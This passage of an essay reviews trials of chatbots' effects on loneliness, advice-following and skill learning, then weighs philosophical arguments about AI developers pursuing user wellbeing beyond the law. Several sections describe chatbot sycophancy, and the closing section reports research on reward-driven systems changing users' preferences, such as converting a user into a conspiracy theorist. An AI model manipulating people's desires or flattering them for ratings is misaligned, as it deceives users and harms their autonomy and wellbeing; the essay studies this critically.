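Other experiments have also found that talking to AI makes people more inclined to do so again. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI system, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had first chosen AI. But talking to AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had originally wanted it.

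Working with OpenAI, the same team then had 981 people talk to a chatbot for five minutes a day for 28 days. Their preferences shifted from humans toward AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. These are stated preferences, and people can prefer a chatbot for some problems and still see their friends as much, as they did in Ibrahim's trial.

A chatbot's memory of its user seems to have only a small effect on how people respond to it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some used a chatbot with access to their earlier sessions, some used one with their answers to a survey, and the rest used one with no information about them. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot, and in how competent and useful they thought it was, came mostly from repeated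 use. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory had no effect on how engaging people found the chatbot or on their mental health, though it made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend. New York's law restricts what a chatbot may remember about minors. These trials involved adults, but they give some reason to doubt that limits on memory will do much to prevent attachment.

### Advice that people follow

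People also ask chatbots what to do about their health, careers and relationships. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people representative of the British population. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing a personal problem with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed its suggestions about hobbies.

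People weren't much more careful when the advice was important. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

The advice didn't improve their wellbeing any more than talking about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the groups were about the same, and both were roughly back where they had started. People who followed the advice did report better wellbeing than people who ignored it, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

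People whose chatbot knew some personal details were slightly more likely to follow its advice than people who got generic advice (77.7% compared with 73.6%). Their wellbeing at the follow-up was also slightly better, but it was no better than that of the hobby group.

The trial is reassuring about the quality of everyday advice. Without the researchers' filter for potentially harmful messages, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one. That is less than 1%, though 1% of a popular chatbot's users is millions of people. Each participant had only one short conversation, and the researchers relied on participants' own reports of whether they had followed the advice.

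These results are awkward for a company that wants to support its users' wellbeing, because the chatbot clearly influenced people's behavior without measurably benefiting them. If people follow advice this readily, bad advice will do more harm.

### Skills

The largest effect in this research is on learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly chose which of 52 software developers could use AI during a learning task, then tested all of them without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the developers who had used AI scored 17% lower (*d* = 0.74) and had not finished the task significantly faster. Those who had handed the work over to the AI scored lowest.

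Unlike most of the others, this experiment included a group that had no AI. But it was small. If the two groups were equal in size, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. It also measured what people learned from one task, and a developer who only wanted working code might not mind learning less.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that other experiments have repeatedly found that AI improves people's work while they are using it but leaves their unaided ability unchanged or lower. The results vary a lot with the design of the interaction. The paper adds that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale, partly because company records show how people use their existing abilities but reveal much less about whether they are acquiring new ones.

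Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI made the doctors more productive at first, but their expertise gradually declined. But they also note that older computer tutoring systems improved learning, and cite early evidence that generative AI can too when developers design it carefully for teaching. A chatbot that asks a student to try the next step probably teaches more than one that supplies the answer, even if the student would prefer the answer.

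### Evidence that chatbots can help

The best evidence of benefit comes from Flourish, an app designed to improve wellbeing. Users have short conversations with a chatbot named Sunnie, which suggests activities such as writing in a journal, going for a walk or paying someone a compliment. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges either to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to wait. Students in the waiting group could still use their college's usual support.

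By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive emotions than the waiting group (*d* = 0.33). Loneliness also fell faster in the app group, and sense of belonging grew more. Scores on a broad measure of flourishing, which includes meaning and relationships, fell slightly in the waiting group and held steady in the app group. The app had no detectable effect on negative emotions, depression, anxiety or stress. Students used it for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week, so even a small benefit would be worth the time.

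The waiting group had nothing new to do, so some of the benefit may come from taking part in any pleasant program, or from students guessing what the researchers hoped to find. The researchers tested many outcomes, and most of the positive results only narrowly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a repeat of the trial might not confirm all of them. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app and sit on its board, and a third, Julian De Freitas, advises it and owns shares. The researchers disclosed this and registered their plan in advance, but an independent trial would be more convincing.

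Flourish also uses streaks and badges to bring people back. Several state laws require companies to limit such rewards for minors when the purpose is to maximize engagement. Flourish's rewards are meant to get students to do things like write in a journal or talk to a classmate. The same feature can apparently help or harm people, depending on what it encourages them to do.

Companion chatbots can also make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that suggest this, including research by De Freitas and colleagues that it describes as short-term. Cachia and colleagues also say that earlier laboratory research found temporary relief from loneliness. In the month-long British trial, the warm chatbots lifted people's mood by an average of 2.5 points out of 100 more than the cold ones did, though this advantage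 shrank over the month. So the lonely man is probably right when he says that he feels better after logging off, but it is much harder to tell whether he will be less lonely next year.

### Companion users after a year

Zhang and colleagues followed users for longer than any of the trials did. They surveyed 1,182 Character AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about twelve months later. According to the paper's subtitle, sustained AI companionship "predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction", which sounds like a clear finding of harm.

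The researchers measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them. None of these initial measures directly predicted wellbeing a year later, when the researchers controlled for initial wellbeing and later chatbot use. The estimates were about −0.03 or −0.04, and none was statistically significant.

The subtitle refers to an indirect path with two steps. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (an association of −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing (an association of about 0.14). Multiplying these gives an indirect association of about −0.02, which is statistically significant but tiny. A person whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average would have wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this path.

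The order of events is also uncertain, because the figures for chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing in this calculation all come from the second survey. Chatbots may have kept people at home, or people who were already at home and unhappy may have turned to chatbots. In Ibrahim's three-week experiment, where researchers assigned the chatbots, the sycophantic one didn't reduce time with others. And nearly two-thirds of the original users never answered the second survey, so those who did may not be typical.

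The study shows that the habit tends to last. People who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship and to confide in them a year later. But 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character AI by then, so some people do lose interest.

### What small averages can hide

Across these trials, chatbots' average effects on wellbeing over a few weeks were mostly small, and many were too small to detect. The effects also depended on design. Flattery from a chatbot made people slightly less satisfied with their friends, while an app that sent students out to talk to people made them slightly less lonely. These results don't show that chatbots are ruining people's lives or that they will cure loneliness.

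Small effects can matter when hundreds of millions of people use a product, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. If wellbeing follows a bell curve and a chatbot lowers everyone's by 0.2 standard deviations, hardly anyone would notice the change, but the share of people in serious trouble, say two standard deviations below the old average, would rise from about 2.3% to 3.6%. However, none of the trials found a drop in overall wellbeing that large, and the 0.2 in Ibrahim's study was for satisfaction with social contact.

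Averages could also hide a few people who suffer badly. Luettgau and colleagues looked for such people and found that between 6% and 8% of each group got noticeably worse on short depression or anxiety questionnaires, whatever they had talked about. Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophancy affected people with weaker social ties no more than others. But these studies sampled the general population under careful supervision, and it would be unethical to assign a suicidal teenager to a sycophantic chatbot. A harm that strikes one user in 10,000 would probably not appear in a trial of 3,534 people, yet it would affect 10,000 people on a service with 100 million users. The lawsuits against OpenAI describe harms of this severity, and the trials neither confirm nor rule them out.

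Nobody has good evidence on the effects of several years of use either. In the British trial, attachment was still rising after four weeks, while mental health hadn't changed. Over several years, people might get bored and stop using chatbots, or gradually let their friendships lapse. The chatbots will also have changed by then. The British trial and the studies by Ibrahim's and Luettgau's teams each used a 2024 model, so even the short-term results may not apply fully to newer systems.

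There is the least evidence on physical health. In Luettgau's trial, 73% of people who discussed a health problem followed the chatbot's advice, but the researchers reported no medical outcomes, such as changes in blood pressure. The man who talks to a chatbot every night might sleep worse because he stays up late, or better because he goes to bed calmer, and none of these studies shows which is more likely.

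## Deciding whether to aim beyond the law

The lonely man's chatbot breaks no law, and the trials suggest that its effect on people like him is small on average and depends on how the company designs it. The company has to decide for itself whether to do anything about that effect. The case for doing something goes roughly like this:

1. Some lawful chatbot behavior leaves users worse off, or fails to help them when it easily could.
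2. Lawmakers leave most of this behavior alone because law is a blunt tool, and not because they have found the behavior harmless.
3. A company designing its own product has finer tools, so most of the lawmakers' reasons for holding back don't apply to it.
4. A company whose product shapes people's lives is responsible for how it shapes them.
5. The company should therefore design the product for users' long-term wellbeing as well as for compliance.

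The trials modestly support the claim about lawful harm. Philosophers have argued about the limits of law for more than 150 years. The claim about responsibility often goes unstated, but the argument fails without it.

### Why lawmakers hold back

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known account of where law should stop. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may use force against someone only "to prevent harm to others". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, this rules out coercing people for their own good or to prevent harm to someone who has consented to it. The lonely man consents to his two hours a night, so on Mill's view a law capping them would be illegitimate even if they were making him miserable.

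The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart kept Mill's focus on harm but allowed the law to protect people from themselves in some cases. He thought Mill had taken his objections to paternalism to lengths that now looked "fantastic", because fewer people still believed that individuals know their own interests best. If Hart is right, a law that shielded the man from his chatbot might be legitimate, and the lack of one may not reflect any objection in principle.

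Joseph Raz went further than Hart. He held that governments may pursue any valid moral goal, including the quality of their citizens' lives, but he limited the means they may use. He objected to coercion because it places one person under another's domination, and because prison also removes most of a prisoner's other options along with the bad one. So Raz could accept a city paying for a walking group, but he would want much stronger grounds for forcing the man to join.

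Raz's view supports going beyond the law, since it implies that the man's loneliness is a proper concern and that only the available tools are wrong. But he probably exaggerated how much freedom coercion takes away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the soccer player Jermaine Pennant, who still played top-division matches while wearing an electronic tag after a drunk-driving conviction. Fining a company for flattering adults would restrict anyone's freedom to run his own life even less. The fear of coercion therefore explains only part of why the law leaves adults' chats alone, and the other reasons are more practical.

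### Which of those reasons bind a designer

A company can't imprison its users, and most of what a chatbot does is talk. In the same passage of *On Liberty*, Mill allows people to reason with a man about his own good, persuade him and even plead with him, as long as they don't force him. A chatbot that suggests a walking group stays well within that limit, but one that locks a user out after an hour exceeds it by taking away an option. Raz's worry about domination applies here too, even without the threat of prison. A lockout is milder than a law because the user could switch to another chatbot, but it would be less mild if every large company adopted the same one.

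Courts also hold back because they need proof that this defendant harmed this plaintiff. Simmonds (1998), in *Law and morality*, raises the general question of whether lawmakers should count only the immediate effects of behavior or also "remote and diffuse" ones. A designer can take diffuse effects into account fairly easily. If people who talk to one version of a chatbot end up less satisfied with their friends than people who talk to another, the company can release the other version without showing that the first harmed any particular person. This lower standard of proof seems fair when the only decision is which version to release.

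Reasoning from remote effects can also be taken too far. Simmonds notes that people have used this kind of reasoning to argue that private immorality, which hurts nobody at the time, eventually harms everyone by lowering moral standards. A company that counted every remote effect could justify steering its users in nearly anything.

Lawmakers also hold back to protect privacy. Patrick Devlin, the judge who argued with Hart about these matters in the 1960s, thought society could in principle punish immorality as such, but he still opposed making adultery a crime. Enforcing such a law would involve officials in people's most intimate relationships. A chatbot company receives the man's secrets because he types them into its product. But to find out whether he is getting lonelier, the company might have to store and analyze months of them, so a company that aims at long-term wellbeing has a motive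 to watch him more closely than one that doesn't.

Some laws backfire. Devlin pointed out that illegal abortions were dangerous largely because the ban left them to unskilled people. A designer faces a similar problem, which is worse in one respect because a specification covers only one company's products, while a statute can cover every company. If the chatbot nags the man about his social life, he may move to an app that tells him his sister never deserved him.

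Of the reasons the law leaves some harms unaddressed, slowness applies least to AI developers. Kolt and colleagues describe the law's "pacing problem", in which legal responses to a new technology tend to come late. They also observe that lawmakers wrote most existing law with humans in mind, so it may miss conduct that is harmless from one person but damaging from software that operates at enormous speed or scale. For example, flattery from one person in a bar doesn't call for a law, but the same flattery delivered to a hundred million people every night may be damaging. A developer can change that behavior in weeks, but it can also undo the change in weeks, while a statute is harder to undo.

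### Duty and aspiration

Even a fast and well-informed legislature wouldn't simply order companies to be good for their users. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that laws have to be clear, reasonably stable and possible to obey, and a company couldn't tell in advance whether it had broken a law that vague.

In *The Morality of Law*, Fuller (1964) distinguished a morality of duty from a morality of aspiration. Duty covers the minimum, such as not killing or stealing, that people need from each other before they can do anything worthwhile together. Aspiration concerns excellence, "the fullest realization of human powers". Fuller compared principles of aspiration to principles of good writing, which describe the perfection a writer should aim at but don't give reliable directions for reaching it.

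Fuller put the moralities of duty and aspiration on a single scale, with a pointer marking where duty ends. In *The Morality of Aspiration*, van der Burg interprets the scale to mean that moral reasons weaken in three ways toward the top: they bind people less strictly, they become vaguer, and their interpretation depends more on the person. Giving money to the poor falls somewhere in the middle. Most people think they should give something, but how much, and to whom, depends on their income and other obligations.

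If lawmakers set legal standards for doctors too low, patients go unprotected, but if the standards are too high, doctors practice defensive medicine and follow protocols that don't suit the patient. So there are good reasons for the law not to require the best possible conduct, but they don't imply that nobody should aim for it.

Lon Fuller's moral scale runs from basic duties at the bottom to the highest aspirations at the top. For chatbots, not coaxing a user to stay online belongs near the bottom, and helping him live a better life belongs near the top. But aspiration in Fuller's sense is mostly something people have for their own lives and work. A company can aspire to make an excellent chatbot, and a user can aspire to have more friends. Fuller's distinction between duty and aspiration doesn't justify the company in aspiring on the user's behalf.

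### From legal silence to responsibility

Even if none of the lawmakers' reasons for holding back applied to a company, it wouldn't follow that the company should act. The law doesn't tell people which novels to read, but it would be strange for a bookshop to conclude that it should therefore improve its customers' taste. Raz thought there is always some reason to bring about something good, which would give the company a weak reason to act. But a customer's sister and the city council would have that reason too, so it doesn't show that the company in particular should act.

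The missing premise has to connect this company to this man. One plausible premise is that people who build something that predictably affects a person's life, and who profit when he relies on it, owe it to him not to make his life worse, and should take some care to improve it when they can tell what would be better for him. Most people will accept that the company shouldn't make his life worse. Someone who thinks a seller owes a customer only an honest product will reject the rest, and much of the disagreement over wellbeing goals is about whether companies should also try to improve users' lives.

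One argument for the premise is that no design is neutral. A developer has to decide how warm the chatbot sounds, what it remembers and whether it ends its answers with a question. Leaving everything to raters' choices pushes the chatbot toward whatever raters like, so that isn't neutral either. Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that large AI systems that handle people's information, advice and social interaction are not neutral tools. They find hidden values even in ordinary safety rules. Hardly anyone objects when a model refuses to help build a bomb, but the same model may help someone run a factory farm more efficiently, and allowing that is also a moral judgment.

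The point also applies beyond chatbots. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024), which made an earlier case for wellbeing as an objective for AI, lists Netflix's autoplay and recommendation algorithm among the things designers could change for viewers' sake.

This is a good answer to a company that claims it merely gives people what they want, because somebody at the company is already influencing how the man spends his evenings. That influence is a reason for the company to consider how it affects him, but it doesn't entitle the company to influence him more. The company might reasonably reduce its influence instead, or let him control the settings.

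A second argument draws on the professions. Van der Burg points out that a doctor's duty to obtain informed consent fits easily into a code of rules, but that a doctor who only follows the code isn't yet a good doctor. One good doctor works on better treatments for breast cancer, and another spends a great deal of time with each patient, but it wouldn't be sensible to require every doctor to do both. Dutch legislators tried to recognize this in a statute on medical treatment, which contains strict rules and also calls for "the care of a good caregiver". Late in the debate, parliament tied that phrase to the existing professional standard, which Van der Burg regrets because it turned an ideal back into a minimum requirement.

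The comparison holds to the extent that a chatbot does a professional's job. If a chatbot answers questions about seizure medication, its maker can't easily dismiss a doctor's standards by saying that the product has no license. But it isn't clear whose standards would apply when it keeps someone company in the evening. Laukkonen and colleagues discuss a proposal to hold AI systems to the norms of whatever role they play, so that developers would judge a tutoring system by the ethics of teaching. This is sensible for a tutoring system, but harder to apply to a general chatbot that a person may treat as a pharmacist and then, a few hours later, as a drinking companion.

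### Whether avoiding harm gives enough direction

Laukkonen and colleagues also argue that avoiding harm doesn't give developers anything to aim at. They picture a system's possible behaviors as a landscape. Bad behavior, such as manipulation or sycophancy, lies in basins that a system can settle into, and safety rules are hills that keep it out. Outside these basins is a wide area of behavior that is merely "not-unsafe", where nothing draws the system toward being good for anyone. They want developers to create other basins, made of stable patterns of behavior that benefit people.

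Laukkonen and colleagues add that prohibitions become less adequate as AI systems work in more settings. A developer has to identify and ban each harm separately, sometimes after it has already hurt people, and a system will run into harms that nobody has banned. A system that aimed at something good might cope better with those. They compare this to psychology, which concentrated on illness for most of the twentieth century. When researchers began to study what makes lives go well, some of them found that building up people's strengths could also reduce psychiatric symptoms. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that a positive aim might bring a similar benefit in AI, but they don't test this.

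The landscape leaves out an aim that chatbots already have, which is to do what the user asks. Someone who wants help with a tax form has supplied all the direction the chatbot needs. The argument works better for the lonely man, who asks only for company. In his case, approval signals supply the missing direction and push the chatbot toward flattery. A developer should probably correct for that push, but it can do so without choosing a goal for him. If the chatbot needs a goal, the man can name one, such as having, by summer, two people he could call. So Laukkonen and colleagues are right that avoiding harm is incomplete, but they need another argument to show that a company should supply the missing goals. They would mostly agree, since they want users and communities to write these goals.

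### A company's idea of a good life

A company's wellbeing goal lacks the legitimacy that makes law attractive as a standard for AI. Kolt and colleagues note that people can contact legislators, comment on draft regulations and serve on juries. Users have no comparable way to influence the people who write a chatbot's specification.

An opponent can also argue that the law is deliberately silent about how adults spend their evenings, because people have incompatible ideals and liberal societies let them choose among these. In *Social Morality and Individual Ideal* (1961), the philosopher P. F. Strawson lists devotion to duty, asceticism, power, the enjoyment of luxury and simple human solidarity, and remarks that one person's outlook can change from one hour to the next. John Rawls argued that laws on the most basic political matters should rest on reasons that reasonable people can share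 despite their different religions and philosophies. Rawls was writing about the state, but if even an elected government shouldn't impose one ideal of life, it is hard to see why a company should get to promote its own to hundreds of millions of people through a default setting.

This objection is very strong, and Laukkonen and colleagues concede much of it. They say a handful of scientists largely determine the values of leading models, and that any centralized attempt to define the good life "inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism". They would let many institutions offer competing sets of values that run on top of a general model, so that a parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. They also describe an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about a thousand demographically representative people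 draft principles for a model. The model trained on those principles showed less social bias and did equally well on standard tests. Consulting people this way is better than asking nobody, but the participants can't vote Anthropic out if it later ignores them.

A better reply is that the objection applies to the company's ideals, not the user's. If the man asks for help finding two people to call, the company doesn't need a public mandate, because the goal is his. It also doesn't need one to stop coaxing him. A company with no wellbeing goal still faces the objection, since nobody voted for training on approval signals either. But these points don't defend a default that nudges everybody toward the company's picture of a full life.

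### Discretion, tools and priorities

A goal as vague as wellbeing also leaves a company free to do more or less what it likes. Van der Maden and colleagues recall that Mark Zuckerberg said publicly in 2018 that wellbeing should be the goal of AI, but it is hard to say what would have counted as his company falling short of that goal. They also cite Sam Harris, who treats values such as fairness and transparency as components of wellbeing. On that view, a company could describe nearly any tradeoff as serving wellbeing. One company could cite it to defend the man's two hours as relief from loneliness, while another could cite it to cut him off after one hour.

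But a company with no wellbeing goal has at least as much discretion, and laws can be vague too, as New York's ban on flattery is. Van der Burg also describes how people can make an ideal definite by choosing one interpretation of it, deriving principles or policies from that, and then deriving rules. "Support the user's wellbeing" might become "don't prolong conversations for the company's benefit", and then "when a user says good night, don't ask another question", which is definite enough to check. Each step loses part of the ideal, and the losses are worst for promoting wellbeing unasked, because what it requires varies so much from person to person.

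Many adults will just want a tool. A nurse who looks up a drug interaction at the end of a double shift doesn't want to hear about sleep, and a man whose wife has just died may want to talk at two in the morning without hearing about support groups. Competent people can reasonably be annoyed when software second-guesses them. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that some users will prefer a system that just follows instructions, and think they should be able to have one. These preferences don't justify a chatbot that coaxes people to stay, but that argument does little to address the case of someone who knowingly asks for flattery.

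The last objection is that developers have limited staff and money, and today's systems, as Kolt and colleagues stress, don't yet reliably obey the law. The lawsuits against OpenAI allege deaths, while the trials mostly found small effects, so work to reduce loneliness slightly could take resources from work to prevent suicides. Putting both goals in one document is also risky. Van der Burg cites a warning from the trade lawyer J. H. Jackson that when a treaty mixes obligations with aspirations, states may start to treat their obligations as mere aspirations. A developer's staff could likewise start to treat a crisis protocol as an aspiration if the same document also covers users' flourishing.

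Some of the work serves both purposes. If the plaintiffs in those lawsuits are right to blame sycophancy, a developer that reduces it prevents grave harm as well as protecting ordinary users. Laukkonen and colleagues don't want to replace safety work, which they credit with raising models' rejection rate for harmful requests from almost zero to more than 97%. They also grant that a developer who can't get a system to follow human intentions is unlikely to get it to support flourishing. The overlap shrinks as the goal becomes more ambitious. Finding out what helps people over several years takes long studies and new kinds of training data, which compete with safety work. A company that takes the objection seriously would start by not undermining its users.

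### What each argument supports

The arguments for going beyond the law don't all support the same goal.

| Argument | Not undermining wellbeing | Supporting it on request | Promoting it unasked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawmakers' reasons for holding back don't bind a designer | Removes an objection | Removes an objection | Removes an objection to suggestions, but not to lockouts |
| No design is neutral | Strong support | Some support, since the user can direct the influence | Little support |
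| Professionals owe more than legality | Support | Strong support | Supports a brief mention where the chatbot does a professional's job |
| Avoiding harm gives no target | Little support, because this goal is itself a kind of harm avoidance | Support, with the user choosing the target | Some support, but no answer to who should choose the target |

The case for not undermining users' wellbeing is the strongest. It relies only on the part of the responsibility premise that most people accept, and the objections about legitimacy and guardianship hardly apply to it. Supporting wellbeing on request needs slightly more justification, because a company could honestly decline to offer that help, just as a bookshop can decline to run a reading group. But a general assistant that already helps with tax forms and job applications would need a special reason to refuse someone who wants help making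 friends.

The case for promoting wellbeing without being asked depends on the disputed part of the premise, and every objection applies to it almost in full. At most, the arguments support making a suggestion that the man is free to ignore.

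## Choosing what counts as wellbeing

Even a company that only wants to avoid undermining its users' wellbeing needs some idea of what wellbeing is. The lonely man enjoys his two hours of chats a night and wants them to continue, but he may be losing friends because of them. Whether the chats are good for him depends on how much each of these facts counts, and philosophers have disagreed about that since Plato.

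*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), sorts the main theories of wellbeing into three kinds. Hedonistic theories hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire-fulfillment theories hold that it is the life that best fulfills the person's desires. Objective list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Perfectionists hold that a good life develops human nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* treats perfectionism as a kind of objective list theory, but a chatbot built on perfectionism would give somewhat different advice from one built on other objective list theories.

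Suppose a thirty-five-year-old accountant asks a chatbot to help her leave a secure job and paint full-time. She has eight months of savings and has sold eleven paintings, mostly to people she knows. No law on chatbots covers her question, and a decent answer depends on what would make her life go well.

### Pleasure

Jeremy Bentham, the best-known hedonist, measured pleasures by their duration and intensity. A chatbot that followed him would try to predict how the accountant would feel in each career, day by day, for decades. It would ask whether she still enjoys painting after six hours of it, and how she sleeps when money is short. If it predicted that a steady job with painting on Sundays would be more pleasant, it would advise her to stay in accounting, however much she wanted to be an artist.

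Robert Nozick's "experience machine" is the standard objection to hedonism. The machine would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, and you wouldn't know they were false. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, which suggests they care about more than how their lives feel. A chatbot could similarly mislead the accountant by telling her every week that her paintings are brilliant. If she never showed them to anyone else, she might stay happy for years, and a strict hedonist could object only that she might find out the truth.

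Hedonists reply that people get more pleasure when they lose themselves in real activities than when they chase pleasure directly, so disliking the experience machine may itself be good for us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the debate unresolved and criticizes philosophers for dismissing hedonism too quickly. But a company has a practical reason to be wary of hedonism, because flattery is an easy way to make users feel good.

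### Satisfied desires

A desire theorist can explain what is wrong with the machine. The accountant wants to paint good pictures, and believing she has painted them doesn't satisfy that desire. A chatbot built on desire theory would find out what she wants and help her get it, which is roughly what chatbots already try to do. The theory became dominant largely through economics, because economists can observe choices more easily than pleasures.

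Deciding which desires count is difficult. Parfit imagines giving you a drug that makes you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The drug is free and always available, and taking it is neither pleasant nor painful. If we add up satisfied desires, the addiction makes your life better, which Parfit finds implausible. He prefers to count only "global" desires, which concern your whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. On this view, the addiction doesn't make your life better, because you would rather not be an addict.

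Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, doubts that the example works. If you want the injection while you are having it, then on Parfit's own account of pleasure you are enjoying it, and the habit is no worse than morning coffee. This is a reasonable defense of a habit that displaces nothing else in your life, but it does little to justify the lonely man's habit, which takes two hours a night that he could spend with other people.

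People can also want the wrong thing because they don't know the alternatives. The encyclopedia describes an orphan raised in a monastery who can stay as a monk or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He chooses to stay because he has no idea what the other lives are like. Some theorists therefore count only informed desires, the ones a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts. On this view, the chatbot would tell the accountant what painters usually earn and how they spend their weeks, then ask whether she still wanted to leave.

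Getting what she wants may not make a person's life go well, even if she is fully informed. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. A desire theorist has to say that counting grass is the best life for her, and some desire theorists accept this. The encyclopedia also gives a more basic objection, which goes back to Aristotle. People want to write a great novel because they think it would be good to write one, so their wanting it can't be what makes it good.

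### Objective goods and human capacities

Parfit's examples of objective goods include knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and being aware of true beauty. His examples of bad things include being deceived or manipulated. A chatbot that used such a list would tell the accountant that painting offers beauty and a chance to develop her abilities, and ask whether she has children who depend on her salary. It might encourage her to paint even if she had never mentioned wanting to.

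That last possibility is why critics call these theories elitist. Someone else decides that beauty is good for the accountant, even if she finds museums dull. One answer is a hybrid theory, which Parfit describes at the end of his appendix without quite endorsing it. On this view, a person benefits when she both has and strongly wants love, knowledge or beauty, while having them without wanting them, or the reverse, has little or no value. Another answer is that a theory of wellbeing doesn't give anybody permission to interfere, so you can believe the grass-counter is wasting her life and still think she has every right to live that way.

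Perfectionists would pay more attention to how the accountant works. If she asked the chatbot to design her paintings, a perfectionist chatbot would be reluctant, because she would get the pictures without becoming more skilled. It might also push her toward whichever career stretched her most, even if she was exhausted and would welcome an easy job. Aristotle thought a good human life consists in exercising reason well, since reasoning is what humans characteristically do. But a person can be an excellent example of a human being and still have a life that isn't good for them.

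### Where the theories agree about the accountant

On all four theories, the chatbot should find out how long her savings will last and give her an honest opinion of her sales. False praise would probably make her miserable later, leave her desire to be a good painter unfulfilled, deceive her, and deprive her of the criticism she needs to improve. A trial also looks sensible on every theory. She could ask for three months' unpaid leave or work four days a week, and see whether strangers buy her paintings.

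The theories give different advice once she has the facts. Suppose she would be poorer and more anxious as a painter but still wants to be one more than anything. A hedonist would advise her to keep her job, while a desire theorist would help her resign. An objective list theorist would have to weigh beauty against security, and a perfectionist would ask whether she has enough talent to develop. A company can avoid choosing between these theories for most of the conversation, but not if she asks whether she should do it.

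### Desires that adapt to a lack of options

Suppose the accountant had never considered painting because nobody in her family could have afforded to paint. She might truthfully say that accounting was all she wanted. *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (Breakey) describes adaptive preferences as those we form in response to our circumstances, typically by scaling back our desires to match what is probable or possible. Jon Elster argued that such preferences are not autonomous. *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (Nussbaum, 2001) argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy, and proposes a list of central human capabilities instead.

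Adaptive preferences are a problem for hedonists as well as desire theorists, because people can be content with very little. The lonely man may say he likes his life well enough after giving up on having friends. But Breakey notes that few writers dismiss adaptive preferences entirely, and it would be insulting to treat every modest ambition as a sign that something is wrong. For example, someone who gives up on professional football at thirty and takes up gardening has adapted well.

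A chatbot usually can't tell from a few messages whether someone has accepted their circumstances or given up too soon. But it can mention options the person may not know about. If the man learns that a chess club meets two streets away and still prefers to stay in, the company has a better reason to trust his preference.

### Desires that the chatbot changes

Unlike poverty or bad luck, a chatbot is trained to get good ratings, which gives it an incentive to change what its users want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out when this incentive arises. A standard model scores every outcome with one fixed reward function. The paper instead uses a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ stands for everything in a person's state of mind that affects how they judge things. The AI system's actions can change θ.

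In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He hates the first exposure and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure at +100. By the third exposure his total is positive, so a system that maximizes the sum of the scores he gives at each moment will convert him.

Using Bob's original preferences instead can also go wrong. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case of Parfit's in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. If he becomes one, he will hate it. A system that serves the original Derek would motivate him to write poetry and keep him at it, though he now scores every day of it at −10. The accountant could easily end up like Derek. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), a system that closely follows users' past preferences will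 also become progressively misaligned as their surroundings change.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences to serve, and find that each one either encourages unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious rule lets the system act only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate the results at least as highly as those of doing nothing. Doing nothing always satisfies this rule, and is sometimes the only way to satisfy it. The chatbot couldn't help the accountant, for example, if she could reach any state of mind in which she would resent having been helped.

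*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) accepts that AI systems will influence what people want and tries to set limits on that influence. One limit is "reflective endorsement", which means that the person, looking back at the end, supports how things went. This is sensible, but Bob's case would easily pass the test, since by the end he likes conspiracy theories. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it with other limits, including some on manipulation.

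Hindsight is an unreliable guide to which choice was better, even without manipulation. Parfit imagines staying home to read *King Lear* and never regretting it, but he might never have regretted going to a party either. Similarly, if the accountant is glad in five years that she left, that doesn't show she would have regretted staying.

It can also be hard to tell whether a change of mind is an improvement. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes participants in a study of moral choices who considered fewer factors in later sessions. They may have stopped thinking carefully, or they may have worked out what mattered to them.

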